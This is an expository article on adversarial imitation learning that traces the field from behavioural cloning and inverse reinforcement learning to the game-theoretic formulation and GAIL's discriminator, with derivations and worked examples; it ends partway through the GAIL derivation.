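# Adversarial imitation learning as a game between a policy and a reward

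## Why did inverse reinforcement learning need a nested loop?

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that teach a program to act from recordings of a demonstrator. Training alternates between small updates to a policy, the rule by which the program picks its actions, and a reward, a numerical score for behaviour. Each policy update aims to raise the program's score, while each reward update aims to raise the demonstrator's score and lower the program's. The approach took its present form in 2016, largely to reduce the computation required by an older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, which solved an entire learning problem each time it revised the reward.

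### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and can be illustrated with a taxi crossing a city. The *state* is the stretch of road the taxi is on. An *action* is a choice at the next junction. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of ending up on each road after each choice (a closed lane may force the taxi straight on). The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number assigned to taking action $a$ in state $s$, for instance minus the minutes it takes. The *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* of a trip is its total reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement learning* searches for a policy with a high expected return, usually by trial and error. The learner makes trips, adds up the rewards, and makes the choices that led to high returns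 more probable.

All of this assumes that somebody can write down the reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) doubted that they could do so for driving, although both could drive. A good driver balances following distance, speed, lane, pedestrians and many other factors, but cannot state the weight of each. Demonstrating good driving is easier, so imitation learning starts from a log of trips by an *expert*. Here, "expert" means only the demonstrator, who does not have to drive optimally.

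### Copying the actions

The simplest way to use the log is *behavioural cloning*, which treats it as a prediction problem with the state as input and the expert's action as the answer. This needs no reward and no further driving, but the log covers only the roads the expert took. Suppose a cloned policy errs at one junction in a thousand and stays lost after an error, because it has no examples from the streets it is now in. On a trip of 100 junctions, it will be lost for about 5 of them on average. On a trip of 200, it will be lost for about 19. Doubling the trip nearly quadruples the number of junctions at which it is lost, since an early mistake can affect every junction after it. In general, with an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step and a trip of $T$ steps, the worst-case loss grows like $\epsilon T^2$. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, observed that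 cloning tends to work only with large amounts of data because errors compound in this way. The problem is much milder where a wrong turn leads straight back to a familiar road.

Cloning also has a subtler defect, because a learner that never runs its own policy cannot find out which of its mistakes matter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a road of three rows. The expert always stays in the middle row, and the goal is to stay out of the bottom one. If the learner's policy tends to slip down a row at its second step, it should move up at its first, so that a slip only returns it to the middle. Cloning teaches it to go straight ahead, as the expert did, so a slip puts it in the bottom row.

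### Learning the reward instead

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A program can then run reinforcement learning on that reward to obtain a policy. Because the policy acts in the environment during training, it is exposed to the results of its own mistakes.

The larger hope was that a reward could be reused in new settings. Abbeel and Ng called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 states with 900,000 transitions between them. A table of turning habits for one destination needs an entry for each transition, so separate tables for every destination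 would need about 270 billion entries. Their reward used weights on 22 path features, such as road type, speed and sharpness of turn, and the same weights served for all destinations. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, make the same argument in general form. Counting table entries somewhat overstates the reward's advantage, since a neural network policy can take the destination as an input and share what it learns across trips.

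In the Pittsburgh study, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the taxi driver's actual route on 7,403 withheld trips, compared with 72% for a rule that predicts the fastest route. The other models tested were also built on rewards or costs, so the study does not compare reward learning with cloning. Abbeel and Ng did make that comparison, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and found that learning a reward took far fewer demonstrations than copying actions, though their copying methods were crude (one of them moved at random in any state it had not seen). *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reported that a learned reward improved route quality by 16–24% on a network with hundreds of millions of states.

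### Matching the expert's features

The same behaviour can be optimal under many different rewards. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Abbeel and Ng therefore aimed to match the expert's return without identifying the true reward. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. In a driving task, $\phi(s)$ might include the current lane and whether the car has just hit another. A policy's expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the vector of discounted feature totals that the policy produces on average. If the learner's totals equal the expert's, the learner earns the expert's return under every $w$, including the unknown true one.

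Each round of the algorithm in "Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" finds the reward weights under which the expert outscores all the policies found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. The algorithm stops once the margin is small. In a driving simulator, it ran for 30 rounds on each of five driving styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible, with two minutes of demonstration per style. The learned policies reproduced all five styles, as judged by eye because there was no true reward to score them with.

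Many different policies can share the same feature totals, however, and something has to choose among them. The answer that became standard is *maximum causal entropy*, from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The causal entropy of a policy is

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t -\gamma^t \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

which is zero for a driver who always makes the same choice in the same place and largest for one who picks at random. Of all the policies that match the expert's features, the principle selects the one with the highest causal entropy, so the model commits itself to nothing that the demonstrations do not require. Researchers still build on it, as in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026).

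"Causal" means that each action depends only on what the driver knows at that moment, not on how later chance events turn out. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows what goes wrong without this restriction. Suppose a driver can take a safe route to a destination worth 1, or a shortcut that gets there half the time and otherwise ends somewhere worth −100. A model that maximises the entropy of whole trajectories treats the lucky outcome as something the driver can choose for a small fixed penalty, so with heavy enough discounting it predicts the shortcut.

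### The loop, step by step

The resulting algorithm has four steps.

1. Guess the weights $\theta$ of a reward $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$.
2. Solve for the policy that maximises expected return plus causal entropy under that reward. With known dynamics this means working backwards from the end of the trip with $Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ and $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $s'$ is the next state. The policy is $\pi(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. Here $Q$ scores an action together with everything that follows it, and $V$ is a softened maximum over actions.
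3. Run the policy forward and compare its feature totals with the expert's.
4. Move $\theta$ by a small multiple of the difference, expert minus policy, and return to step 2.

Step 3 relies on a quantity that recurs throughout this subject. The *occupancy measure* of a policy,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a|s) \sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s\,|\,\pi),$$

is how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Expected return is then the plain sum $\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, and the feature totals are the same sum with $\phi$ in place of $r$. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so matching the expert's occupancy everywhere amounts to matching the expert.

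In an example with two routes, an expert driver takes the motorway on 80% of days and local streets on the rest, and each route is a feature with its own weight. With both weights at zero, the policy takes each route half the time. The expert's motorway frequency exceeds the policy's by 0.3, so with a step size of 1 the weights become 0.3 and −0.3, and the policy then takes the motorway 65% of the time. Another round brings this to 71%, and further rounds approach 80%, where the weights differ by $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Without the entropy term, the best policy would always take the higher-scoring route, so no unequal weights could reproduce a driver who uses both.

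The correction in step 4 requires the feature totals of the policy that is best for the *current* weights $\theta$, and those totals are unknown until step 2 has finished. Once $\theta$ changes, the old policy is out of date. An outer loop therefore adjusts the reward, and each pass includes an inner loop that runs reinforcement learning to convergence.

### What the inner loop costs

For two routes, the inner loop is one line of arithmetic, and for a city with a known map, it is a planning computation. But a robot with unknown dynamics has to learn each policy by trial and error. Suppose, for illustration, that learning one good policy takes a million environment steps and the outer loop needs 100 reward guesses, for a total of 100 million steps. At ten steps a second, learning one policy takes about 28 hours of continuous operation, and the full run takes almost four months.

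The classical algorithms can need far more interactions in the worst case. Swamy and colleagues proved that on some problems the number grows like $|A|^T$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the length of the task, just to come within half of the best achievable value of the expert's return. With two actions and 30 steps, $|A|^T$ is about a billion. An example is a maze where only one sequence of turns earns any reward, though few practical tasks are that hard. Still, as they point out, the classical approach reduces imitation to repeatedly solving a harder problem, reinforcement learning.

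Complaints about the nested loop are more common than measurements of its speed. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Expert-Learner Zero-Sum Games* (2023) tested a two-loop method on a small control problem, where the controller consists of just two numbers. The two-loop method took 170 seconds and 3,370 updates, 2,783 of them in the inner loop. The paper's own method took 4 seconds and 51 updates. A comparison with one other method on a toy problem cannot establish a general ratio, but one would expect most of the updates to be in the inner loop.

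One remedy keeps the loop and makes each solution cheaper. Swamy and colleagues start the learner from states in the expert's log, so that it need not discover them by exploration. This replaces the exponential cost with a polynomial one per round, though in the worst case the quadratic build-up of errors returns. Cooke, Klyne and Zhang (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, turned instead to *potential-based shaping*, which adds to the reward the change in some function $\Phi$ of the state:

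$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the destination, the taxi collects a little reward for every mile of progress and does not have to wait until arrival to learn whether it chose well. The optimal policy stays the same, because over a trip the added terms telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

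The policy doesn't affect the starting state, and the final term vanishes if $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the trip, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. This also limits what can be learned from demonstrations, because the difference between the expert's and the learner's expected returns is the same with or without the shaping term. Classical inverse reinforcement learning therefore gives no basis for choosing a reward that is easy to learn from over one that is hard to learn from.

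### Moving both a little at a time

The more radical remedy, modeled on *generative adversarial networks*, doesn't require the inner loop to finish. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced these networks in 2014. A generator network turns random noise into samples, such as images. A discriminator network receives a sample $x$ and outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data. The discriminator learns to distinguish real samples from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. For a fixed generator, the ideal discriminator is $D(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x))$, the share of the probability at $x$ that comes from the real data. This equals one half everywhere once the generator matches the data. In practice, training alternates small updates to the two networks,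 without training either to completion before updating the other.

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same two roles. The policy generates behaviour, and the reward separates it from the expert's. Some researchers had already stopped running the inner loop to completion. In guided cost learning, as Gleave and Toyer describe it, the policy gets only a few reinforcement learning steps after each change of reward, and reweighting its trajectories compensates for the policy not being optimal. Ho and other co-authors had earlier alternated between fitting a linear reward to the current policy and taking one cautious policy step, which let them train neural-network policies on tasks with hundreds of observed quantities. Ho and Ermon's algorithm, GAIL, replaced the linear reward with a discriminator.

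In the illustrative budget above, using 10,000 environment steps per reward correction instead of a million would allow 1,000 corrections with a tenth of the original total steps. But the classical correction was derived for a policy that had fully adapted to the current reward. Computing it with a half-trained policy gives a different quantity, and the old argument that the loop converges to the right solution no longer applies. Sapora and colleagues note that there is also no longer any assurance that a new policy trained on the final reward will perform well.

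## How does imitation become a game between a policy and a reward?

Once the inner loop stops early, the policy and the reward are both still changing, so "the best policy for the current reward" no longer describes where training should end. Game theory instead treats the two as opposing players and looks for an *equilibrium*, a policy and a reward from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

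### The payoff

Let $J(\pi,r)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy. Sapora and colleagues write the game as

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\; J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards allowed in the game. The payoff is the amount by which the expert outscores the learner. The policy player minimises it and the reward player maximises it, so one player's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game *zero-sum*. In terms of occupancy measures, the payoff is

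$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a).$$

The reward player therefore does best by assigning high rewards where the expert goes more often than the learner, and low rewards where the learner goes more often. The rewards in $\mathcal{R}$ must be bounded, for example between −1 and 1, because doubling a reward doubles the payoff.

The policy player can hold the payoff to zero by copying the expert exactly. The reward player can always get at least zero if $\mathcal{R}$ contains the negative of each of its members, because whenever $r$ gives a negative payoff, $-r$ gives a positive one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Of Moments and Matching* that, under these conditions, perfect play gives a payoff of exactly zero.

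The smallest useful example has one state and two actions. The expert picks action 1 with probability 0.8 and the learner picks it with probability $x$. Let $w$ be the reward for action 1 minus the reward for action 2, limited to between −1 and 1. The payoff is then

$$(0.8-x)\,w.$$

If $x=0.5$, the reward player's best choice is $w=1$, for a payoff of 0.3. If $x=0.9$, its best choice is $w=-1$, for a payoff of 0.1. At $x=0.8$, the payoff is zero for every $w$. The policy player does best by always picking action 1 when $w$ is positive and never picking it when $w$ is negative. It is indifferent to $x$ only when $w=0$. The only equilibrium is therefore $x=0.8$, $w=0$. This is also called a *saddle point*, because the policy player can't lower the payoff by changing $x$ and the reward player can't raise it by changing $w$.

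At this equilibrium the learner behaves like the expert, but the reward is constant because their behavior no longer differs. The reward therefore doesn't reflect the expert's evident preference for action 1.

### Why use the worst reward?

It may seem odd to train a taxi on whichever reward makes its driving look worst. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, derive the idea from a list of constraints. The learner should do at least as well as the expert under the true reward $r^*$. Nobody knows $r^*$, but if it belongs to $\mathcal{R}$, it is enough to do at least as well under every reward in $\mathcal{R}$. Taking the maximum checks all of these constraints at once:

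$$J(\pi_E,r^*)-J(\pi,r^*)\;\le\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\,\big[J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the *imitation gap*, which nobody can measure. The right-hand side depends only on the two sets of behaviour and the chosen set of rewards, so an algorithm can estimate and reduce it.

Suppose the expert takes 20 minutes over a trip and brakes hard twice. Policy A takes 18 minutes and brakes hard six times, and policy B takes 21 minutes and brakes hard twice. The true reward might be minus the minutes, minus the number of hard stops, or some weighted average of the two. A's worst shortfall relative to the expert is 4, on braking, and B's is 1, on time, so B is the better choice in the game. B is three minutes slower than A, which is worse if the passengers care only about time, but it makes four fewer hard stops, which is better if they care only about braking.

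The reward in this game is therefore the member of $\mathcal{R}$ under which the current policy falls furthest short of the expert, not an estimate of what the expert wants. It can change completely when the policy changes.

How closely the policy must imitate the expert depends on the choice of $\mathcal{R}$. If the passengers also dislike tunnels and no reward in the set accounts for tunnels, a policy can reach a payoff of zero and still displease them. Ho and Ermon raise this objection to rewards built from a few hand-picked features, which generally fail to reproduce the expert unless someone designs the features very carefully. But if the set is very large, the learner must match everything the expert does, including the expert's mistakes.

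### The game of 2007

The game formulation predates the fast algorithms now used to solve it. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire objected that Abbeel and Ng's feature matching guarantees a learner that performs about as well as the expert, even when the expert performs badly. They kept the reward as a weighted sum of features, $w\cdot\phi(s)$, but required the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. This assumes that someone has already specified whether more of each feature is good, which is often much easier than specifying how good it is.

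Under this assumption $\mathcal{R}$ no longer contains the negative of each reward, and the learner can beat the expert. It also never has to do worse. If the reward player moves first, the learner can choose the best policy for that reward, which scores at least as high as the expert. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves does not affect the outcome of perfect play, so the learner has a strategy that does at least as well as the expert even when the reward player moves second. That strategy may be a *mixed policy*, which draws one policy at random at the start of the trip and follows it to the end.

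Their algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), uses a method that Yoav Freund and Schapire had devised for games too large to write down. With $k$ features and $T$ rounds, it works as follows.

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Solve reinforcement learning for the resulting reward.
3. Compute the new policy's feature totals $\mu_i$ and compare them with the expert's, $\mu_{E,i}$.
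4. Multiply the weight of feature $i$ by $\beta^{G_i}$, where $G_i=\tfrac14\big[(1-\gamma)(\mu_i-\mu_{E,i})+2\big]$ and $\beta=1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T})$. Rescale the weights to add up to 1 and return to step 2.
5. After $T$ rounds, return the mixed policy that gives each of the $T$ policies an equal chance.

The score $G_i$ ranges from 0, when the learner is as far behind the expert as possible, to 1, when it is as far ahead as possible. Since $\beta$ is below 1, a high score shrinks a feature's weight, which shifts emphasis to the features on which the learner lags. With three features and 100 rounds, $\beta$ is about 0.87. If the first policy scores 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the three features, their weights change from a third each to 34.5%, 33.3% and 32.2%.

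So the reward changes by about one percentage point, and step 2 then solves an entire reinforcement learning problem in response. Syed and Schapire reduced the number of rounds but kept the nested loop, so each round took as much computation as before. Their bound on the number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, so going from 3 features to 300 multiplies it by about five, whereas the bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm grows at least a hundredfold.

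Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm, MWAL, in a small driving simulator with three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm had the same collision rate, while MWAL drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. From this expert, MWAL learned to drive at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road. It did equally well without any demonstrations, so in that case the signs of the features, not the expert, seem to have determined the result. When the signs are uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend including both each feature and its negative, which returns the value of the game to zero and makes the algorithm mimic the expert again.

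### Rewards as multipliers

Ho and Ermon reached the same kind of game from the other direction, by asking what policy results from running inverse reinforcement learning and then reinforcement learning on its output. The five steps below restate their argument using rewards instead of costs, with the causal entropy weighted by a number $\lambda>0$ (they take $\lambda=1$ in this derivation).

The search can run over occupancy measures instead of policies because the two correspond one to one. Valid occupancy measures satisfy a set of linear equations, which require the discounted visits to each state to equal the visits that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive through transitions. Any weighted average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid, so the set is convex. Expected return is linear on this set, and causal entropy is strictly concave, meaning it curves downwards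 everywhere.

We can write imitation as a constrained problem in which we maximise the causal entropy $\lambda H(\rho)$ over all valid occupancy measures $\rho$, subject to $\rho(s,a)=\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)$ for every state and action. The problem looks trivial because only the expert's own occupancy measure satisfies the constraints, but trying to solve it by a standard method is useful.

**Attach a price to each constraint.** The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces each constraint by a price on violating it. Call the price $r(s,a)$. The constrained problem becomes

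$$\min_\rho\,\max_r\;\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\rho(s,a)\big)-\lambda H(\rho).$$

This expression is the objective of the imitation game with an entropy term added, and its Lagrange multipliers are the rewards. If the learner visits some state-action pair less often than the expert, a large enough reward there makes the expression arbitrarily large. The maximum over rewards is therefore finite only if the learner visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does.

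**Swap the order.** Now fix the prices first. The expert's term does not depend on $\rho$, so the inner problem is to maximise expected return plus causal entropy, which is the reinforcement learning step of the classical loop. What remains is a function of the reward alone:

$$g(r)=J(\pi_E,r)-\max_\pi\big[J(\pi,r)+\lambda H(\pi)\big].$$

Maximising $g$ is maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The slope of $g$ with respect to $r(s,a)$ is $\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_r}(s,a)$, where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for $r$. A small step along this slope is the classical correction, expert minus policy. *Dual ascent* solves a constrained problem by repeatedly solving for its original (primal) variables and then adjusting the multipliers on its constraints (the dual variables). Ho and Ermon observe that the nested loop is dual ascent, with reinforcement learning as the problem solved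 each time.

Because of the convexity established in the first step, swapping the order of minimization and maximization does not change the optimal value. The best reward and the best policy form a saddle point of a single expression. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward, and reinforcement learning on that reward finds the policy. Strict concavity makes the optimal policy unique, so the policy found is the expert's.

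The nested loop is therefore only one way to reach the saddle point. An algorithm does not have to finish finding either the reward or the policy before updating the other.

Exact matching is a poor goal with a real log, however, because most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in it. Their estimated occupancy is zero, so a learner that matched the estimate would have to avoid them all. Ho and Ermon therefore subtract a convex penalty $\psi(r)$ from the payoff to discourage extreme rewards. The maximum over rewards then becomes a finite measure of the mismatch between the two occupancy measures, and different penalties give different measures. A penalty that allows only rewards from a set of weighted feature sums produces the games of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire, with entropy added. GAIL uses a penalty that turns the reward player into a classifier.

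The argument also relies on searching over occupancy measures. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) note in *Online Apprenticeship Learning* that the problem is convex in the learner's feature totals but not in the policy itself. When the policy is a neural network, the saddle point of the idealised problem is still the target, but the problem lacks the convexity that guarantees the minimum and maximum can be swapped.

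### Two actions with entropy

Adding entropy to the two-action example changes the payoff to

$$(0.8-x)\,w-\lambda H(x),\qquad H(x)=-x\ln x-(1-x)\ln(1-x),$$

with no limit on $w$ this time. Setting the slope in $x$ to zero gives $w=\lambda\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, and setting the slope in $w$ to zero gives $x=0.8$. The saddle point is therefore

$$x=0.8,\qquad w=\lambda\ln 4\approx 1.39\,\lambda.$$

The learner behaves as before, but the reward is now higher for action 1. With $\lambda=1$, this is the $\log 4$ that the classical loop approached in the motorway and local streets example.

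The reward can determine the policy only if the objective includes entropy. Without it, the equilibrium reward is flat, and a learner trained afresh on that reward could end up with any policy. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that choosing a better reward cannot always fix this, because every fixed reward has at least one optimal policy that never randomises. No reward can therefore make a randomised policy the only optimal one. With entropy in the objective, $w=\lambda\ln 4$ has exactly one best response, $x=0.8$.

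The size of the reward means little by itself, though, because the expert's behaviour determines only the ratio $w/\lambda$, and the person running the algorithm chooses $\lambda$. A learner trained on the same $w$ with half the entropy weight would pick action 1 about 94% of the time. Some experts also have no finite reward of this kind. For an expert who picks action 1 with probability $p$, the saddle is at $w=\lambda\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

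The example also illustrates a result from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the policy player always gives its best response, the payoff as a function of $w$ is

$$g(w)=0.8\,w-\lambda\ln\!\big(1+e^{w/\lambda}\big).$$

This equals $\lambda$ times the average log-probability that the best-response policy assigns to the expert's choices. With $\lambda=1$ it is −0.69 at $w=0$, peaks at −0.50 at $w=\ln 4$, and falls to −0.65 at $w=3$. The worst-case reward therefore also makes the expert's choices most probable, so the adversarial game and maximum-likelihood estimation give the same reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this holds in general when the expert's true occupancy measure is available, and also for a finite log if the dynamics are deterministic. With a finite log and random dynamics, the two objectives differ by a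 correction for chance outcomes in the recorded trips. The game then remains convex in the reward, while the likelihood in general does not, which is a practical reason to use the game.

### Who moves, and how far

In each round, a player can either play a *best response*, a strategy that is optimal against the opponent's current one, or adjust its strategy slightly. The adjustment usually follows a *no-regret* update rule, such as multiplicative weights, under which the player's average loss approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The main algorithms differ in which player plays a best response and which makes small adjustments.

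In the nested loop, the policy plays a best response to the current reward, while the reward changes in small steps. Both the maximum-entropy version and Syed and Schapire's version work this way. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes such arrangements as leader-follower games, in which the slow player commits to a move and the fast player optimises against it. Leading is generally an advantage, but in a zero-sum game it doesn't change the value of the game.

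In 2016, Ho and his co-authors alternated between computing the worst-case reward for the current policy and taking a small step to improve the policy under that reward. When rewards are weighted sums of features and the weight vector has length at most 1, the worst-case reward takes one line of arithmetic, because its weight vector points from the learner's feature totals to the expert's. If the expert is ahead by 3 on one feature and by 4 on another, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and the payoff is 5. The policy then takes one gradient step as if this reward were fixed. This works because the reward already maximizes the payoff, so small changes to the reward have no first-order effect on it. A small enough step therefore lowers the worst-case shortfall itself. For neural-network policies, Ho and his colleagues guarantee convergence only to a local minimum.

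*Small steps for both.* Shani and colleagues update each player once per round by *mirror descent*, which follows the slope while penalising distance from the previous strategy. In rewards, with step size $\eta$, their policy update amounts to

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a|s)\,e^{\eta Q_k(s,a)},$$

where $Q_k(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the *current* policy. In the classical loop, $Q$ assumed optimal behaviour from then on, which is what made it expensive. Here the learner only has to evaluate the policy it already has. If it is split evenly between two actions and $\eta Q_k$ is 0.3 higher for the first, the next policy picks the first action 57% of the time. GAIL also belongs in this group.

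Small policy steps can save data as well as computation. In Zahavy and colleagues' analysis, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples when the policy takes single steps, and at least $1/\epsilon^3$ when it solves each round's problem approximately. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as much data with single steps and at least 1,000 times as much with approximate solutions. But the comparison assumes that the reward player is given the learner's occupancy measure. If the algorithm has to estimate it from new trips each round, it again needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ samples in total.

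In the remaining combination, both players give a best response to the opponent's last move, which can make them cycle forever, according to Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. Abbeel and Ng's simpler "projection" algorithm also solves for both the reward and the policy in every round, but it avoids cycling because it chooses each reward in response to an average of all the policies so far.

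Papers call these strategies "primal" and "dual", after the two kinds of variable in the constrained problem, but use the terms inconsistently. Swamy and colleagues' 2021 paper and Sapora and colleagues' 2024 paper both call a method dual when the policy gives a best response and the reward takes no-regret steps. A primal method has a no-regret policy and a best-response reward in the 2021 paper, but no-regret steps for both the policy and the reward in the 2024 paper.

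| Policy | Reward | Example | 2021 label | 2024 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Small steps | Maximum causal entropy loop | Dual | Dual |
| Small steps | Best response | Ho and colleagues | Primal | None |
| Small steps | Small steps | GAIL | Primal, as an approximation | Primal |

GAIL is primal under both definitions because a reward that learns much faster than the policy stays close to a best response. In the 2021 paper, Swamy and his co-authors make one of their algorithms primal by giving the discriminator a higher learning rate than the policy.

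## How does GAIL play this game with small steps?

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) alternates between reward and policy, like the algorithm Ho and colleagues published earlier in 2016. It replaces that algorithm's computed worst-case reward with one learned by a neural network.

### The forerunner and its limit

The first version of the earlier algorithm took plain gradient steps. Gradient estimates from a limited number of trips are very noisy, so this version learned slowly, and large steps could make it diverge. Ho and colleagues therefore adapted *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method from 2015. TRPO looks for the best improvement that satisfies

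$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]\le\Delta,$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the average runs over states that the old policy visited. The limit therefore applies to the change in behaviour, not to the change in parameters. With $\Delta=0.01$, a policy split evenly between two actions can move to about 57% and 43%, but no further.

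In a driving simulator, the TRPO version trained a neural network that took 610 numbers as input, mostly rangefinder readings of road edges and other cars. It imitated some driving styles better than others. The learned policy averaged 148 km/h when imitating an aggressive human driver who averaged 158, but 110 km/h when imitating an evasive driver who averaged 150.

The reward was still a weighted sum of hand-picked features. Ho and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that a much larger class of rewards, trained like the adversary in a generative adversarial network, might make exact imitation possible.

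### A penalty that turns the reward into a classifier

Ho and Ermon needed a penalty on rewards that makes imitation from a finite log workable without restricting the reward to a few features. Written in rewards, their choice is

$$\psi(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\,r(s,a)-\log\big(1-e^{-r(s,a)}\big)\big]$$

if $r$ is positive everywhere, and infinity otherwise. The average runs over the expert's state-action pairs, so the penalty adapts to the data. For a single pair, it is lowest at $r=\log 2\approx 0.69$, where it equals 1.39. It rises to 2.45 at $r=0.1$ and goes to infinity as $r$ approaches zero, so the reward player has to give the expert a clearly positive reward. For large $r$, it grows about as fast as $r$ itself, so there is little to gain from giving the expert enormous rewards.

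When we subtract this penalty from the payoff of the game, the expert's plain reward terms cancel:

$$\sum_{s,a}(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi)\,r-\psi(r)=\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_{\pi_E}\log\big(1-e^{-r}\big)-\rho_\pi\,r\Big].$$

Now let $D=1-e^{-r}$, which lies between 0 and 1. Equivalently, $r=-\log(1-D)$. The right-hand side becomes

$$\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_{\pi_E}\log D+\rho_\pi\log(1-D)\Big].$$

This is the usual score for a classifier that estimates the probability $D$ that a pair came from the expert. It adds $\log D$ for each expert pair and $\log(1-D)$ for each learner pair, so a confident mistake lowers the score a lot. Finding the worst-case reward under this penalty is therefore the same as training the best possible classifier.

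The best achievable score is the *convex conjugate* of the penalty, $\psi^*(x)=\max_r\,[x\cdot r-\psi(r)]$, evaluated at $x=\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi$. By the duality result, running inverse reinforcement learning with this penalty and then reinforcement learning on its output gives the policy that minimises $\psi^*$ minus the entropy term. This policy is the hardest for an ideal classifier to distinguish from the expert, with some preference for randomness.

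Ho and Ermon found the penalty by working backwards from the classifier. Their construction accepts any strictly decreasing convex classification loss, and each loss gives its own penalty and measure of mismatch between the two occupancies. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) credits GAIL with formalising this connection. The GAIL paper uses costs and lets $D$ stand for the probability that a pair came from the learner. Santana (2025) points out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that most modern implementations label the expert as 1.

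### The ideal discriminator

If $D$ can take a separate value at every state-action pair, we can maximise each term of the sum by itself. Setting the slope to zero gives $\rho_{\pi_E}/D=\rho_\pi/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

To find the best score, rescale both occupancy measures to add up to 1 and let $m$ be their average. The denominator of $D^*$ is then $2m$, and the factor of 2 contributes $-\log 2$ for each of the two distributions. The best score is

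$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\pi_E}\|m)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|m)-2\log 2.$$

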